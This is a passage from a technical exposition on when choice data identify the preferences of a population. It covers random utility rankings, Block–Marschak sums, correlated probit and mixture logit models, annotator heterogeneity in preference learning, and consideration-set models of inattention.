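With more options, some equivalent populations are several swaps apart. Caradonna and Turansick give an example with six options, in which each of three rankings has a third of the population:

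| | First third | Second third | Final third |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | abcdef | baefcd | cdbafe |
| After exchanging cdef and efcd | abefcd | bacdef | cdbafe |
| After exchanging ef and fe | abefcd | bacdfe | cdbaef |

The populations in the top and bottom rows give the same choice probabilities on every menu, but no single swap turns one into the other. The sequence of swaps between them uses bacdef, a ranking that nobody holds in either population.

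Caradonna and Turansick prove that two populations are observationally equivalent if and only if a finite sequence of swaps, each moving some share of the people, turns one into the other. An analyst can list the possible swaps once and use them for any data. To find the largest possible share of suburban commuters, for instance, the analyst starts from any population that fits the data and chooses how much of each swap to apply so that this share is as large as possible and no share is negative. Standard software can solve this linear program.

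Sher and colleagues set up similar programs directly from the choice probabilities. Theirs also work when people have faced only some of the menus, but they need one variable per ranking, so they quickly become very large as the number of options grows.

### What Block–Marschak sums reveal

Some facts about the population don't change when people swap. In 1960 H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak published a formula for the share of people who rank x above everything else on a menu A and below everything that isn't on A:

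q(x, A) = sum of (−1)^(|B| − |A|) · P(x | B) over every menu B that contains A

Here |A| is the number of options on menu A. Suppose there are four options, a, b, c and d, and people's choices split evenly on every menu. To find the share who rank c third and d last, we start with the half who choose c over d. We then subtract the third who choose c from {a, c, d}, since they rank c above a, and the third who choose c from {b, c, d}, since they rank c above b. Both thirds include everyone who ranks c first, so we add back the quarter who choose c from the full menu. The share is 1/2 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/12.

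Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that two populations produce the same choice shares exactly when all their Block–Marschak sums match (cited in Caradonna and Turansick, 2024, *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*). He also showed that some population of fixed rankings fits the choices if and only if none of the sums is negative. A decoy that raises another option's share makes one of the sums negative, so no mixture of fixed rankings can explain the increase.

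Adding up an option's q values over all sets of the same size that contain it gives the share of people who put that option in a particular place. In the example with even splits, q(c, {a, c}), q(c, {b, c}) and q(c, {c, d}) are 1/12 each, so a quarter of the people put c third. The observer can therefore identify the result of any voting system that awards points for each place in a ranking, even if nobody has filled in a ranked ballot.

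An option's average rank is even easier to find, because choices from pairs are enough. The average rank of x is one plus the sum of the shares of people who prefer each other option to x. Two thirds of the commuters prefer the train to the bus, and a quarter prefer the bicycle to the bus, so the bus's average rank is 1 + 2/3 + 1/4, or about 1.92.

Choices from pairs don't show how much people disagree about where an option ranks. If half the people rank three options abc and half rank them cba, choices from every pair split evenly and every option has an average rank of 2. The same is true if all six rankings are equally common. But everyone ranks b second in the first case, and only a third do in the second. Choices from all three options distinguish the two cases, because nobody chooses b in the first.

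Sher and colleagues show that choices can also reveal how people rank whole menus, if people value a menu by the best option on it. Suppose a town can afford either train and bus or train and bicycle. The 30% of commuters who would choose the bus from all three prefer the first menu, the 10% who would choose the bicycle prefer the second, and the rest are indifferent because they would take the train either way.

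Some people prefer menu A to menu B and menu B to menu C. They are the ones who would choose something that is on B but not C if offered everything on B and C, but would switch if the options on A were added. The same subtraction as for three options gives their share. This doesn't always extend to four menus, because each might contain only one option, which makes the problem the same as for four options.

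Block–Marschak sums leave out the correlation between choices, such as whether voters who prefer rail to buses also tend to prefer bike lanes to congestion pricing.

Falmagne's theorem also gives a short argument that swaps are enough. Take two observationally equivalent populations of equal size. Each option is the favourite of equally many people in both, so we can pair each person in the first with someone in the second who has the same favourite. Next, group the people in the first population by which options they have left to rank. The Block–Marschak sums guarantee that the number of people in each group who put a given option next is the same as among their partners. We can then exchange lower parts within each group so that each person's next option matches their partner's. Repeating this for each place turns the first population into the second using only swaps.

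### When only one population fits

A swap can't move people unless somebody holds the rankings involved, so some choice data fit only one population, even with many options.

Each ranking can be drawn as a path that starts with all the options and crosses off the favourite, then the next favourite, until none are left. A Block–Marschak sum gives the share of people who cross off a particular option from a particular remaining set. If people reach a set by two different steps and leave it by two different steps, we can't tell from the sums how many took each combination. In Fishburn's example, everyone reaches the set {c, d}. Five eighths get there by crossing off b and three eighths by crossing off a. Three eighths then cross off c and five eighths cross off d.

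When a population fits the choices observed from every menu, another population may fit them too. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, proves that this happens if and only if the first population contains two rankings that, for some k, have the same top k options but order those options differently and also order the rest differently. An analyst can check for such pairs by comparing the population's rankings two at a time.

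If everyone ranks a first and b second and people disagree only about c and d, the condition holds and pooled choices identify the share of each ranking. The same is true if the population contains only the rankings abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, because no two of these have the same top one, two or three options. Pooled choices identify the shares even when these four rankings are equally common and majority preferences form a cycle, with three quarters of people preferring a to b, three quarters b to c, three quarters c to d, and three quarters d to a.

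Logit choices from four or more options never identify the shares of rankings in the population. As Turansick points out, every Block–Marschak sum is positive in the logit model, so a swap is always available. If choices split evenly on every menu drawn from four options, the population may contain all 24 rankings in equal shares, or only 12 rankings, each held by a twelfth of the people. There are 64 populations of the second kind, because either of two pairs of rankings will do for each of the six possible pairs of top options. The choices identify the logit utilities up to a constant, but not the shares of rankings.

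Turansick proves that if more than one population fits the observed choices, those populations don't all contain the same rankings. An observer who can't identify the shares therefore can't identify the full set of rankings that people hold either. So with four or more options, choices from menus can never confirm that every ranking has at least one supporter.

### Ruling out rankings in advance

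An analyst may assume that nobody holds certain rankings. In *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, Chambers and Turansick show that if choices are to identify the shares, whatever the shares are, the analyst can permit at most (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2 rankings of n options. This is one more than the number of independent choice probabilities because the shares must sum to one. The limit is 18 of the 24 rankings of four options, but only 50 of the 120 rankings of five. With nine options, the analyst must rule out more than 99.5% of the rankings.

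A list can be much shorter than this and still fail, as Fishburn's four rankings do. Removing any one of the four makes the remaining shares identifiable. If nobody holds bacd, for instance, everyone who chooses b from the full menu holds badc, and everyone who chooses c over d holds abcd. Each group is three eighths of the voters, so the remaining quarter hold abdc. Chambers and Turansick generalize this method of finding one share at a time into a condition that guarantees identification. Some lists of the maximum length meet the condition, but other lists can be identified without meeting it.

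The estimated share of suburban commuters depends on which ranking the analyst rules out. It is a quarter if the analyst rules out bacd and five eighths if the analyst rules out abcd. Both assumptions fit the choices perfectly. But an analyst who ruled out abdc would discover the mistake, because five eighths of the voters would then have to hold abcd, and only three eighths choose c over d.

A theory of behaviour can provide the list. In another of Caradonna and Turansick's examples, the options are four lotteries:

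| Lottery | Smaller prize | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 50% chance of $10 | 50% chance of $20 |
| b | 50% chance of $5 | 50% chance of $25 |
| c | 25% chance of $10 | 75% chance of $20 |
| d | 25% chance of $5 | 75% chance of $25 |

Anyone who prefers more money to less ranks c above a and d above b. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers b to a also prefers d to c. Only five rankings satisfy these conditions: dcba, dcab, dbca, cdab and cadb. The only swap among them that would change anything exchanges the endings of dcba and cdab, producing dcab and cdba. But cdba violates the theory because it puts b above a and c above d. Choices therefore identify the share of each ranking. This conclusion assumes that people treat risk as expected utility theory describes, which the previous discussion of lotteries gave reasons to doubt.

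A weaker assumption may not be enough. Sher and colleagues consider the assumption that everyone prefers an option that is at least as good as another on every feature and better on at least one. If each of four flats is smaller but cheaper than the last, none is better on both size and price. People can then still rank the flats in any order, so Fishburn's example still applies.

### Assumptions about how tastes go together

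Other assumptions pick out one population by specifying how people's choices from different menus are related. Some are beliefs that the choices could contradict. Others fit any choices that fixed rankings can explain, so for this kind of data they are only conventions. Unlike setting the bicycle's utility to zero, these conventions affect the answers to questions that people care about.

Single-crossing requires an order for the options, such as by price. It assumes that people can also be ordered so that, from one end to the other, preferences between any two options switch at most once, and always towards the more expensive one. In 2017 Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu proved that at most one such population can fit the choices. The assumption is natural when the options are investments ordered by risk and people differ mainly in how much risk they will accept.

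Single-crossing is harder to defend for Fishburn's voters. If the order is a, b, c, d, the line consists of the rankings badc, abdc and abcd, and a quarter of the voters are suburban commuters. If the order is a, b, d, c, the line consists of bacd and abdc, and five eighths of the voters are suburban commuters. The commuters' share is therefore at one end of its range or the other, depending on whether congestion pricing comes before or after bike lanes. Turansick makes the same point about a version with only two rankings, where reversing the order of c and d replaces the whole population with a different one.

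Single-crossing is an assumption about people that their choices can refute. Chambers and Turansick show that it allows at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings of n options, or four rankings of three options. The logit commuters hold all six possible rankings, so they violate single-crossing under every order of train, bus and bicycle. In Fishburn's example, both orders fit, and the choices give no reason to prefer either.

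Suleymanov (2024), in *Branching-independent random utility model*, assumes branching independence: among people with the same set of top k options, the order of those options is independent of the order of the rest. This assumption does not rely on a predetermined order. Five eighths of Fishburn's voters prefer rail to buses and five eighths prefer bike lanes to congestion pricing, so under branching independence the share of suburban commuters is 5/8 × 5/8, or 39%. For logit choices, the assumption leads to the Plackett–Luce model of rankings.

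*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* reports Suleymanov's proof that whenever fixed rankings can explain a set of choices, exactly one branching-independent population fits them. Such choices therefore can't be evidence against the assumption of branching independence. Branching independence would be surprising in real voters, because their views on rail and bike lanes may both depend on where they live. It has some appeal as a convention because it adds no correlation beyond what the choices require.

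Caradonna and Turansick propose swap progressivity, which extends single-crossing to data that single-crossing can't fit. It again starts from an order of the options and puts people in a line. Whenever two people have the same top k options, including the case where k is zero, the one further along the line must give the next place to an option at least as high in the order. Suppose the order is a, b, d, c, which ranks the policies by cost to the city. A voter with abcd must stand further along than one with badc, because a comes before b. But these two voters have the same top two options, and d comes before c, so the voter with badc must also stand further along. The population therefore can't contain both rankings, which leaves only abdc and bacd.

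Exactly one swap-progressive population fits any set of choices that fixed rankings can explain. If a single-crossing population fits those choices, it is that one. The guaranteed fit is convenient for the analyst, but it also means that finding a swap-progressive population that fits is no evidence that people differ along a line.

| Assumption | Suburban commuters | Voters who lose on both rail and bike lanes | Could the choices refute it, if fixed rankings fit? |
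|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rankings only | 25% to 62.5% | 0% to 37.5% | No |
| Single-crossing, order a, b, c, d | 25% | 0% | Yes |
| Single-crossing, order a, b, d, c | 62.5% | 37.5% | Yes |
| Branching independence | 39% | 14% | No |
| Swap progressivity, order a, b, c, d | 25% | 0% | No |
| Swap progressivity, order a, b, d, c | 62.5% | 37.5% | No |

An analyst who only wants to predict choices from menus of these four policies can use any row, since all the rows give the same predictions. This evidence supports only the range in the first row for the number of voters who would lose on both decisions. The analyst could justify a narrower range with knowledge of the voters or with records that link each voter's choices.

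## Populations described by correlated or mixed utilities

An analyst who can't identify the share of people who hold each ranking can describe the population with fewer numbers, usually by assuming a form for the distribution of utilities. Utilities might follow a bell curve, people might fall into a few types, or people might differ only in how much weight they give to an option's features. Each assumption restricts how tastes can go together, and under each one, some kinds of choice data identify the population.

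### Correlated normal utilities

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) studies the correlated probit model, in which the utilities of n options follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariances Σ. An analyst can use the correlations to predict one of a person's choices from another. In a model fitted to Netflix ratings, the correlation was 0.56 between the utilities of Spider-Man and Spider-Man 2, and −0.41 between those of Memento and Pearl Harbor. By contrast, a logit model with a single set of utilities makes the same prediction for everyone, whatever they chose before.

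The share of people who choose i over j is

P(i over j) = Φ((μ_i − μ_j)/σ_ij), where σ_ij² = Σ_ii + Σ_jj − 2Σ_ij

Here Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and σ_ij is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. If similar options share most of their noise, σ_ij is small, and even a small gap in means produces near-unanimous choice. This explains why almost everyone chooses the cheaper of the two train tickets that differ by 10p.

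Adding the same random amount to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, doesn't change any choice. The free parameters are therefore the n − 1 gaps between means and the n(n − 1)/2 values of σ_ij, minus one for the scale. With three options, there are four free parameters but only three pair probabilities. In general, there are n − 2 more free parameters than pair probabilities. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that for any means and covariances of three or more options, infinitely many other means and covariances give the same pair probabilities.

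Suppose people choose a over b 69% of the time, b over c 69% and a over c 84%. All three of these populations fit:

| Mean gap, a to b | Mean gap, b to c | σ_ab | σ_bc | σ_ac | Shares of a, b and c on the full menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1 | 55%, 30%, 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 63%, 27%, 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 69%, 30%, 1% |

Each row changes the gaps between means and scales each σ in proportion, so every ratio stays the same. The first gap could be anything from a third of the second to three times the second. These limits hold because the three values of σ are the sides of a triangle, so none can exceed the sum of the other two.

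When all the means are equal, or zero in the usual normalization, every pair splits 50:50 whatever the correlations, so the pairs provide no information about Σ. The shares from the full menu do depend on Σ. If we draw the three options as the corners of a triangle with sides σ_ab, σ_bc and σ_ac, each option's share is one half minus its angle divided by 360°, so an equilateral triangle gives each option a third.

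In an example from the economist Gérard Debreu, a and b are red buses run by two companies and c is a blue bus. If 27.5% of people choose each red bus and 45% choose the blue bus, the angle at c is 18°, and σ_ab is 0.31 times as long as each of the other two sides. If c is instead a compromise between two opposed options, with an angle of 120°, only 17% choose it from all three, even though half would choose it over either of the others alone.

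### From rankings of three to means and covariances

Rankings of three options supply five independent probabilities for the four parameters. Nobody has to fill in a ranking to provide them, because choices from pairs and triples are enough:

P(i first, j second, k third) = P(j | {j, k}) − P(j | {i, j, k})

This is the same subtraction that gave the shares of the commuters' rankings, and it uses the pairs as well as the triple. With three options, choices from the triple alone give only two independent shares, which can't determine four parameters. So when Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call best-of-three data sufficient, the claim depends on having pair choices too. (With more options, overlapping triples supply more shares, but the proof doesn't cover triples on their own.)

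The proof is geometric. Only differences in utility matter, and three options have two independent differences, so each person can be represented as a point in a plane. The points where two given options have equal utility form a line through the origin. The three such lines divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking, and the share of people with a ranking is the share of the population's bell-shaped distribution that lies in that ranking's wedge.

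Stretching the plane can make the cloud round, with a standard deviation of one in every direction. The lines stay straight and still pass through the origin, and each wedge still holds the same share of people, but the angles between the lines change. The new angles contain all the information about the covariances.

The pair shares locate the centre of the cloud. If 69% of people prefer a to b, the centre is half a standard deviation from the line where a and b tie, on a's side. Two such lines form a wedge on the far side of both from the centre. If the angle of this wedge widens while the centre stays at the same distance from each line, the share of people inside always rises, so only one angle matches the observed share. That observed share is the share of one ranking or the sum of the shares of several.

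In the last step, the utility difference between a and c is the difference between a and b plus the difference between b and c, so the three differences form a triangle whose sides are the values of σ. The known angles determine the sides up to the overall scale. Multiplying each σ by the distance from the centre to the corresponding line gives the gap between the means.

With more than three options, each triple gives a triangle with its own unknown scale. If two triples share a pair, the σ of that pair must be the same in both, which puts their triangles on the same scale. A chain of shared pairs puts the triangles for all the options on one scale.

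Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use fewer than n² of the possible triples and prove that about n²/ε² rankings of them, up to some further factors, are enough to estimate every mean and covariance to within ε. They also prove that no method can improve much on n²/ε², because each pair of options must appear together in roughly 1/ε² observations. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, and each triple contains three of them, so the data must include at least 1,650 different triples.

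One of the further factors is γ⁻²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Three options have six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The result is useful for understanding how the need for data grows with the number of options and the desired accuracy, but not for deciding how many rankings a survey should collect.

### What the correlations add in practice

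Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the model by drawing six options for each person, revealing how that person ranked four of them, and predicting the choice between the other two. They began with simulated populations. These are some of the median accuracies:

| Means | Covariances | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Plus or minus one | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
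| Equal | Random | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Random | Plus or minus one | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random | Random | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Random | No correlation | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

In the first row, where the means are equal, training on pairs was no better than guessing, which fits the theory exactly. With unequal means, pairs give some information about the correlations, and in the third row training on them worked as well as training on triples. In the last row, the probit trained on pairs did worse than the logit because it fitted correlations that didn't exist and that the data couldn't rule out.

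The results were much less dramatic on real preferences. The researchers used ratings of jokes and films and rankings of sushi, in 16 combinations of dataset and features. The probit did better when trained on best-of-three choices than on pairs in all 16, by up to five percentage points. But even with best-of-three training, its median accuracy was higher than the logit's in only one, a sushi survey in which everyone had ranked every option, by 0.68 to 0.66. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attributed this to strong mean effects, such as some films being more popular than others. The pair-trained probit was worse than the logit in all 16, so an analyst who has only pairs may do better to ignore correlations than to estimate them.

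The correlations mattered more for choosing what to offer. Under the logit, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. Under the best-of-three probit, it was sea urchin and ordinary tuna, because sea urchin divides people and appeals most to those who care less for tuna. Menus of two or three kinds chosen with this probit included the favourite of more people than those chosen with the logit.

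### A few types of chooser

Another common assumption is that everyone belongs to one of k types, each with its own logit utilities. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) works out how many types the data can distinguish when every person provides a full ranking, which is more informative than a choice from a menu.

"Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models" proves that k types are not identified if there are 2k − 1 options or fewer. Two types therefore need at least four options, and with four or more, full rankings identify every population of two types. The paper's guarantee for more types is weaker. If there are m ≥ 6 options and k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, full rankings identify all populations of k types except a set of measure zero.

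| Options | Some populations are not identified if there are at least | Almost all populations are identified with up to |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 types | 2 types |
| 8 | 5 types | 6 types |
| 10 | 6 types | 24 types |

Identification fails when a weighted sum of several types' ranking probabilities, with both positive and negative weights, is zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two different populations with the same ranking probabilities.

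In 2008 Gormley and Murphy described Irish voters as four blocs, using rankings of five candidates. The first result applies to four types when there are fewer than eight options, and the weaker guarantee doesn't cover five options. Zhao and colleagues point out that a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. They don't show that one does, but the blocs need further justification before anyone treats them as real groups.

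When the data are choices from menus, the size of the menus matters as well. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, give an example in which all options except the first are equally good, and the observer knows that two thirds of people belong to one type and one third to the other:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of option one for two thirds of people | 4/9 | 4 |
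| Weight of option one for the other third | 64 | 0 |
| Weight of every other option | 1 | 1 |
| Option one's share of a pair | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Option one's share of a triple | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Option one's share of a menu of four | 40.4% | 38.1% |

In the first population, a minority loves option one and the majority mildly dislikes it. In the second, the majority likes it and a minority never chooses it. Choices from pairs and triples can't distinguish the two populations. If there are only three options, full rankings can't either, because the choice shares from the pairs and the triple determine the share of every ranking.

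Identifying the utilities is easier when the two types are equally common. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that if the observer knows this, menus of two and three options always identify both sets of utilities. Pairs alone are not always enough, as the two balanced populations in the first section showed. A single menu of three options distinguishes those populations, because when options one, two and three are offered together, option three gets 35% of choices if the same people like both option one and option two, and 29% if different people do.

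*Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (Tang, 2020) extends this to any known split between the types. When the observer sees every menu, identification fails only for a set of populations of measure zero. Tang conjectures from numerical experiments that identification never fails with four options.

Pairs alone can be enough if the observer accepts some exceptions, since they generically identify two types when there are at least five options. Counting shows why four are too few. With n options, two types have 2(n − 1) utility differences and one mixing share, which makes seven unknowns for four options but only six pairs. Five options give nine unknowns and ten pairs. Counting can't prove that identification succeeds, and Zhang and colleagues needed new methods because earlier proofs relied on richer data, such as triples or several choices known to come from the same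 type of person. Whether pairs can fully reveal differences between people therefore depends on the model. They almost always can under the two-type model, but they can't under the normal model, however many options there are.

### Feature weights that vary continuously

In a mixed logit model, each person's utility for an option is w·φ_x, where φ_x lists the option's features and the weights w vary from person to person. Given w, choices follow the logit model. The unknown is the distribution of w across the population.

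Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask when an AI developer could learn this distribution from annotators' choices. The answer depends on what each annotator contributes:

| Data from each person, with unlimited people | Is the distribution of w identified? |
|---|---|
| One choice between two answers | No |
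| One choice among three answers | Yes, under the conditions below |
| Many choices between two answers with varied features | Yes, because each person's w is identified |

For the first row, Chidambaram and colleagues consider a population in which half the people have weights w and half have −w. These people split evenly on every pair of answers, however strong their preferences are. The problem also arises without perfect balance. Suppose 60% of people like long answers, with weight w on length, and 40% dislike them equally strongly. In a second population, 20% have weight w and the other 80% don't care about length. The share choosing the longer of two answers is the same in both populations, whatever the lengths.

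In general, replacing indifferent people with equal numbers of people with utilities w and −w changes no pair probability. The two-type model avoids this problem in nearly all cases because such a change would usually create a third type, unless the original types were exact opposites or one of them was indifferent.

Adding a third answer reveals the difference between the two populations. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, with lengths of −1, 0 and 1, and w is 3. Then 5% of the population with two opposed camps choose the medium answer, compared with 28% of the mostly indifferent population.

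A short calculation shows what the third option adds. Suppose one answer has a single feature with a small value t and the others have zero. With one other answer, the first answer's share is

1/2 + E[w]t/4 − E[w³]t³/48 + …

where E denotes an average over people. Only odd powers appear, so the average of w² is invisible, and with it the spread of tastes. With two other answers, the share is

1/3 + 2E[w]t/9 + E[w²]t²/27 + …

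and the t² term reveals the spread. Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a general theorem from Fox and colleagues (2012), which requires that:

- menus contain at least three options;
- the features of every option vary continuously over a region that includes zero;
- people's weights are independent of the features of the options they see;
- the moments of w (the averages of its powers) don't grow too quickly, so that they determine the distribution.

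Normal and uniform distributions easily meet the last condition. The second is much harder to meet, because a feature such as citing a source is either present or absent and so can't vary continuously, and a fixed list of films has only as many feature values as films. The third holds if a developer assigns prompts and answers to annotators at random. It is doubtful when people write their own prompts, since those who ask for poems may differ in taste from those who ask for code.

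The third row of the table avoids these conditions but asks more of each person. Someone's weights follow from that person's own log-odds if the feature differences between the answers span every dimension. That takes at least as many varied pairs as there are features, and a realistic reward model may use thousands. (Asking one annotator repeatedly is a matter of survey design.)

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the contrast between pairs and triples with simulated people, each of whom made a single choice among phrases describing personality traits. Two of the three types were exact opposites and made up 30% of the population each. An algorithm alternated between estimating each person's type and training a language model for each type. These were the accuracies of the best model for each type:

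| Training data | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| Choices among three | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| True types known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Choosing among three options helped with the opposed types, where the theory predicts a benefit, but the results were still far from what the developers could have achieved by knowing the types. The test also can't separate the effect of identification from the effect of having more information, because a choice among three rules out two alternatives instead of one.

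### Why unrestricted rankings still aren't identified

These results are consistent with Fishburn's example because each concerns a smaller set of possible populations. In that example, choices from every menu of four policies leave the shares of rankings undetermined.

With four options, the normal model has eight free parameters, and the choices provide 17 independent probabilities. At most one normal population can fit them. But if no utility difference is fixed, a normal population contains people with every ranking, so some of them can swap the lower parts of their rankings without changing any choice probability. The resulting population fits equally well but isn't normal. Choices from menus can therefore refute the normal model, but even a perfect fit doesn't show that the population is normal.

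Pooled choices do not show how each person's choices are related, so that information comes from the assumed shape. An AI developer needs it to predict someone's next choice from their earlier ones, and records of several choices by the same person can check it. The tests that revealed how each person ranked four options, and then predicted that person's choice between two others, are therefore more relevant evidence than a good fit to pooled shares.

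Mixed logit is a less obvious case because it can be almost as flexible as unrestricted rankings. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) proves that models of this kind can come arbitrarily close to any population of fixed rankings exactly when the options' feature vectors are affinely independent, meaning that no option's features are a weighted sum of the others' with weights that add up to one. Four options therefore need at least three features. With three suitable features, one mixed logit population can come arbitrarily close to the version of Fishburn's voters with the fewest suburban commuters, and another to the version with the most. These two mixed logit populations would make almost the same choices from every menu.

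The theorem from Fox and colleagues still holds, because it concerns an observer who sees the options' features vary continuously, as when a shop tries many prices, and who assumes that each person's weights stay the same. Four options with fixed features supply only 17 numbers, which can't determine an unrestricted distribution of weights. The variation in features and the assumption that utility is linear in them provide the rest of the information.

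### When the assumed shape is wrong

A model that assumes the wrong distribution of tastes can fit the choices exactly and still mislead. Suppose half of a population has weight 3 on length and half has weight −3, and people choose among short, medium and long answers. Every pair splits evenly, and when all three are offered, their shares are 47.6%, 4.7% and 47.6%. A normal model with equal means reproduces all these shares exactly, with an angle of 163° at the medium answer and 8.5° at each of the others. In the fitted population, tastes cluster around indifference, although nobody in the true population is indifferent. An analyst who used this model to find out whether people were polarized would be relying on the normal assumption for the answer.

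An assumed shape can also be too restrictive to fit the choice data. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* examines sales in a DVD market with four options: three products and buying nothing. Each option has two features. If utility is linear in the features, each person ranks the options by their position along some direction in a plane. As the direction turns through a full circle, the order changes at most 12 times, so at least half of the 24 possible rankings never occur. Adding a fixed utility for each option doesn't remove the problem across menus.

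In this market, no linear mixed logit can make many customers switch between products one and three, or between two and four. The paper describes a hypothetical retailer who has to drop product one or product two, and for whom product three is the most profitable:

| Share of customers | Ranking, best first | If their favourite is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Three, nothing, one, two | Not affected |
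| 25% | One, three, two, nothing | Buy product three |
| 25% | Two, nothing, three, one | Buy nothing |

The retailer should drop product one, since its buyers would move to product three, the most profitable. But the linear model can't predict a large move from one to three, and it may wrongly predict that product two's buyers would stay if product two were dropped. A retailer who trusted the model might drop product two and lose a quarter of the customers.

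An analyst can check for affine independence before collecting any choices, because it depends only on the features. Adding squares and products of features can restore it, but it also adds parameters to estimate.

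## Options overlooked and choices made in error

An observer can know every choice probability exactly and still misjudge what people value, because people overlook some options and sometimes choose badly among those they notice. If people pick an option 30% of the time, they may dislike it, or they may love it but usually overlook it.

### Attention as a fixed probability

Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a person whose ranking of the options never changes. The person notices each option x on the menu with probability γ(x), independently of the others, and picks the highest-ranked option they have noticed. The noticed options are the consideration set. If it is empty, the person takes a default, such as leaving the shop. The person picks x only if they notice x and miss everything they like better, so

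P(x | menu) = γ(x) × (product of 1 − γ(y) over every option y on the menu that ranks above x)

Suppose a café customer likes soup best, then pie, then salad. The customer notices the soup 30% of the time, the pie 50% and the salad 80%.

| Menu | Soup | Pie | Salad | Buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, pie, salad | 30% | 35% | 28% | 7% |
| Soup, pie | 30% | 35% | – | 35% |
| Soup, salad | 30% | – | 56% | 14% |
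| Pie, salad | – | 50% | 40% | 10% |

A logit model fitted to choices from the full menu would rank pie first. When the café offers only soup and salad, the customer buys salad almost twice as often as soup, despite preferring soup.

Choices from the full menu alone cannot rule out any ranking. A customer who likes salad best, then pie, then soup would produce the same top row if they noticed those dishes 28%, 49% and 81% of the time, respectively. So would a customer with any of the other four rankings, if they noticed each dish at a suitable rate.

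Removing options from the menu resolves this. Without the soup, the shares of pie and salad both rise by a factor of 1/0.7. Without the pie, the salad's share doubles but the soup's stays at 30%. Without the salad, neither of the other shares changes. Removing an option raises the shares of exactly those options that rank below it, so the ranking must be soup, pie, salad. The observer can also work out attention from how often the customer buys nothing, even without knowing the ranking:

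γ(soup) = 1 − √(0.35 × 0.14 / 0.10) = 0.3

The three numbers under the root are the "buys nothing" shares for soup and pie, soup and salad, and pie and salad. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices from all menus identify both the ranking and the attention probabilities. The choices can also refute the model, which implies, for example, that if removing the soup raises the pie's share, removing the pie does not raise the soup's.

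Inattention can also look like a context effect. Suppose a commuter likes a blue bus and a red bus equally, prefers both to the train, and independently notices each of the three half the time. Adding the red bus to a menu of blue bus and train raises the odds of choosing the blue bus over the train from 2:1 to 3:1, because the commuter is now less likely to notice only the train.

### What the attention model assumes

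The result depends on an option getting the same attention on every menu. In the discussion-paper version of the article, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) prove that if attention can vary freely with the menu, any ranking of the options fits any set of positive choice probabilities. They defend fixed attention by citing a study that found at most a weak correlation between considering one brand and considering another. But this finding doesn't show that people look as carefully at each of 40 options as at each of three.

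What an observer can infer also depends on what happens when the person notices none of the options. Suppose the person keeps looking until they notice something, and picks option one over option two 30% of the time. Option one could be the favourite, noticed 23% of the time on each look, with option two noticed 70% of the time. Or option two could be the favourite, with option one noticed 30% of the time and option two 41%. A third option can reveal which ranking is right. In the café, removing the soup or the salad doesn't change the odds between the other two dishes, but removing the pie changes the odds of soup against salad from 30:28 to 30:56. Only removing the middle option can change the odds between the other two, and it always favours the lowest-ranked option, so the person ranks soup first, pie second and salad third. Horan (2019), in *Random consideration and choice*, studies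 more generally what an observer can learn when the data don't record people choosing nothing.

Even when the model fits perfectly, γ may not measure attention. Manzini and Mariotti point out that someone would make the same choices if they were "in the mood" for soup 30% of the time and otherwise preferred nothing to soup. If the waiter mistakenly brings soup to a customer who ordered pie, the customer will be pleased if they had overlooked the soup but annoyed if they weren't in the mood for it. Choices from menus don't distinguish these two customers.

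### When nobody knows what people considered

Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume much less about attention. They suppose only that everyone considers at least κ of the N available options, and they let consideration depend on preferences in any way. A person can therefore overlook at most N − κ options, so they always pick one of their N − κ + 1 favourites.

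Suppose 60% of commuters choose the train, 30% the bus and 10% the bicycle. If everyone considers all three, the train is the favourite of 60%. If everyone considers at least two, choosing the train shows only that the person doesn't rank it last. It follows only that at most 40% rank the train last, at most 70% the bus and at most 90% the bicycle. The train could still be everyone's favourite or nobody's. If any number of commuters might consider only one option, the choices reveal nothing about preferences.

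Barseghyan and colleagues get tighter bounds by adding a model of utility. For any group of options, the share of people who choose from the group must be at least the share whose N − κ + 1 favourite options are all in it. The identified set consists of the parameters that satisfy all these inequalities.

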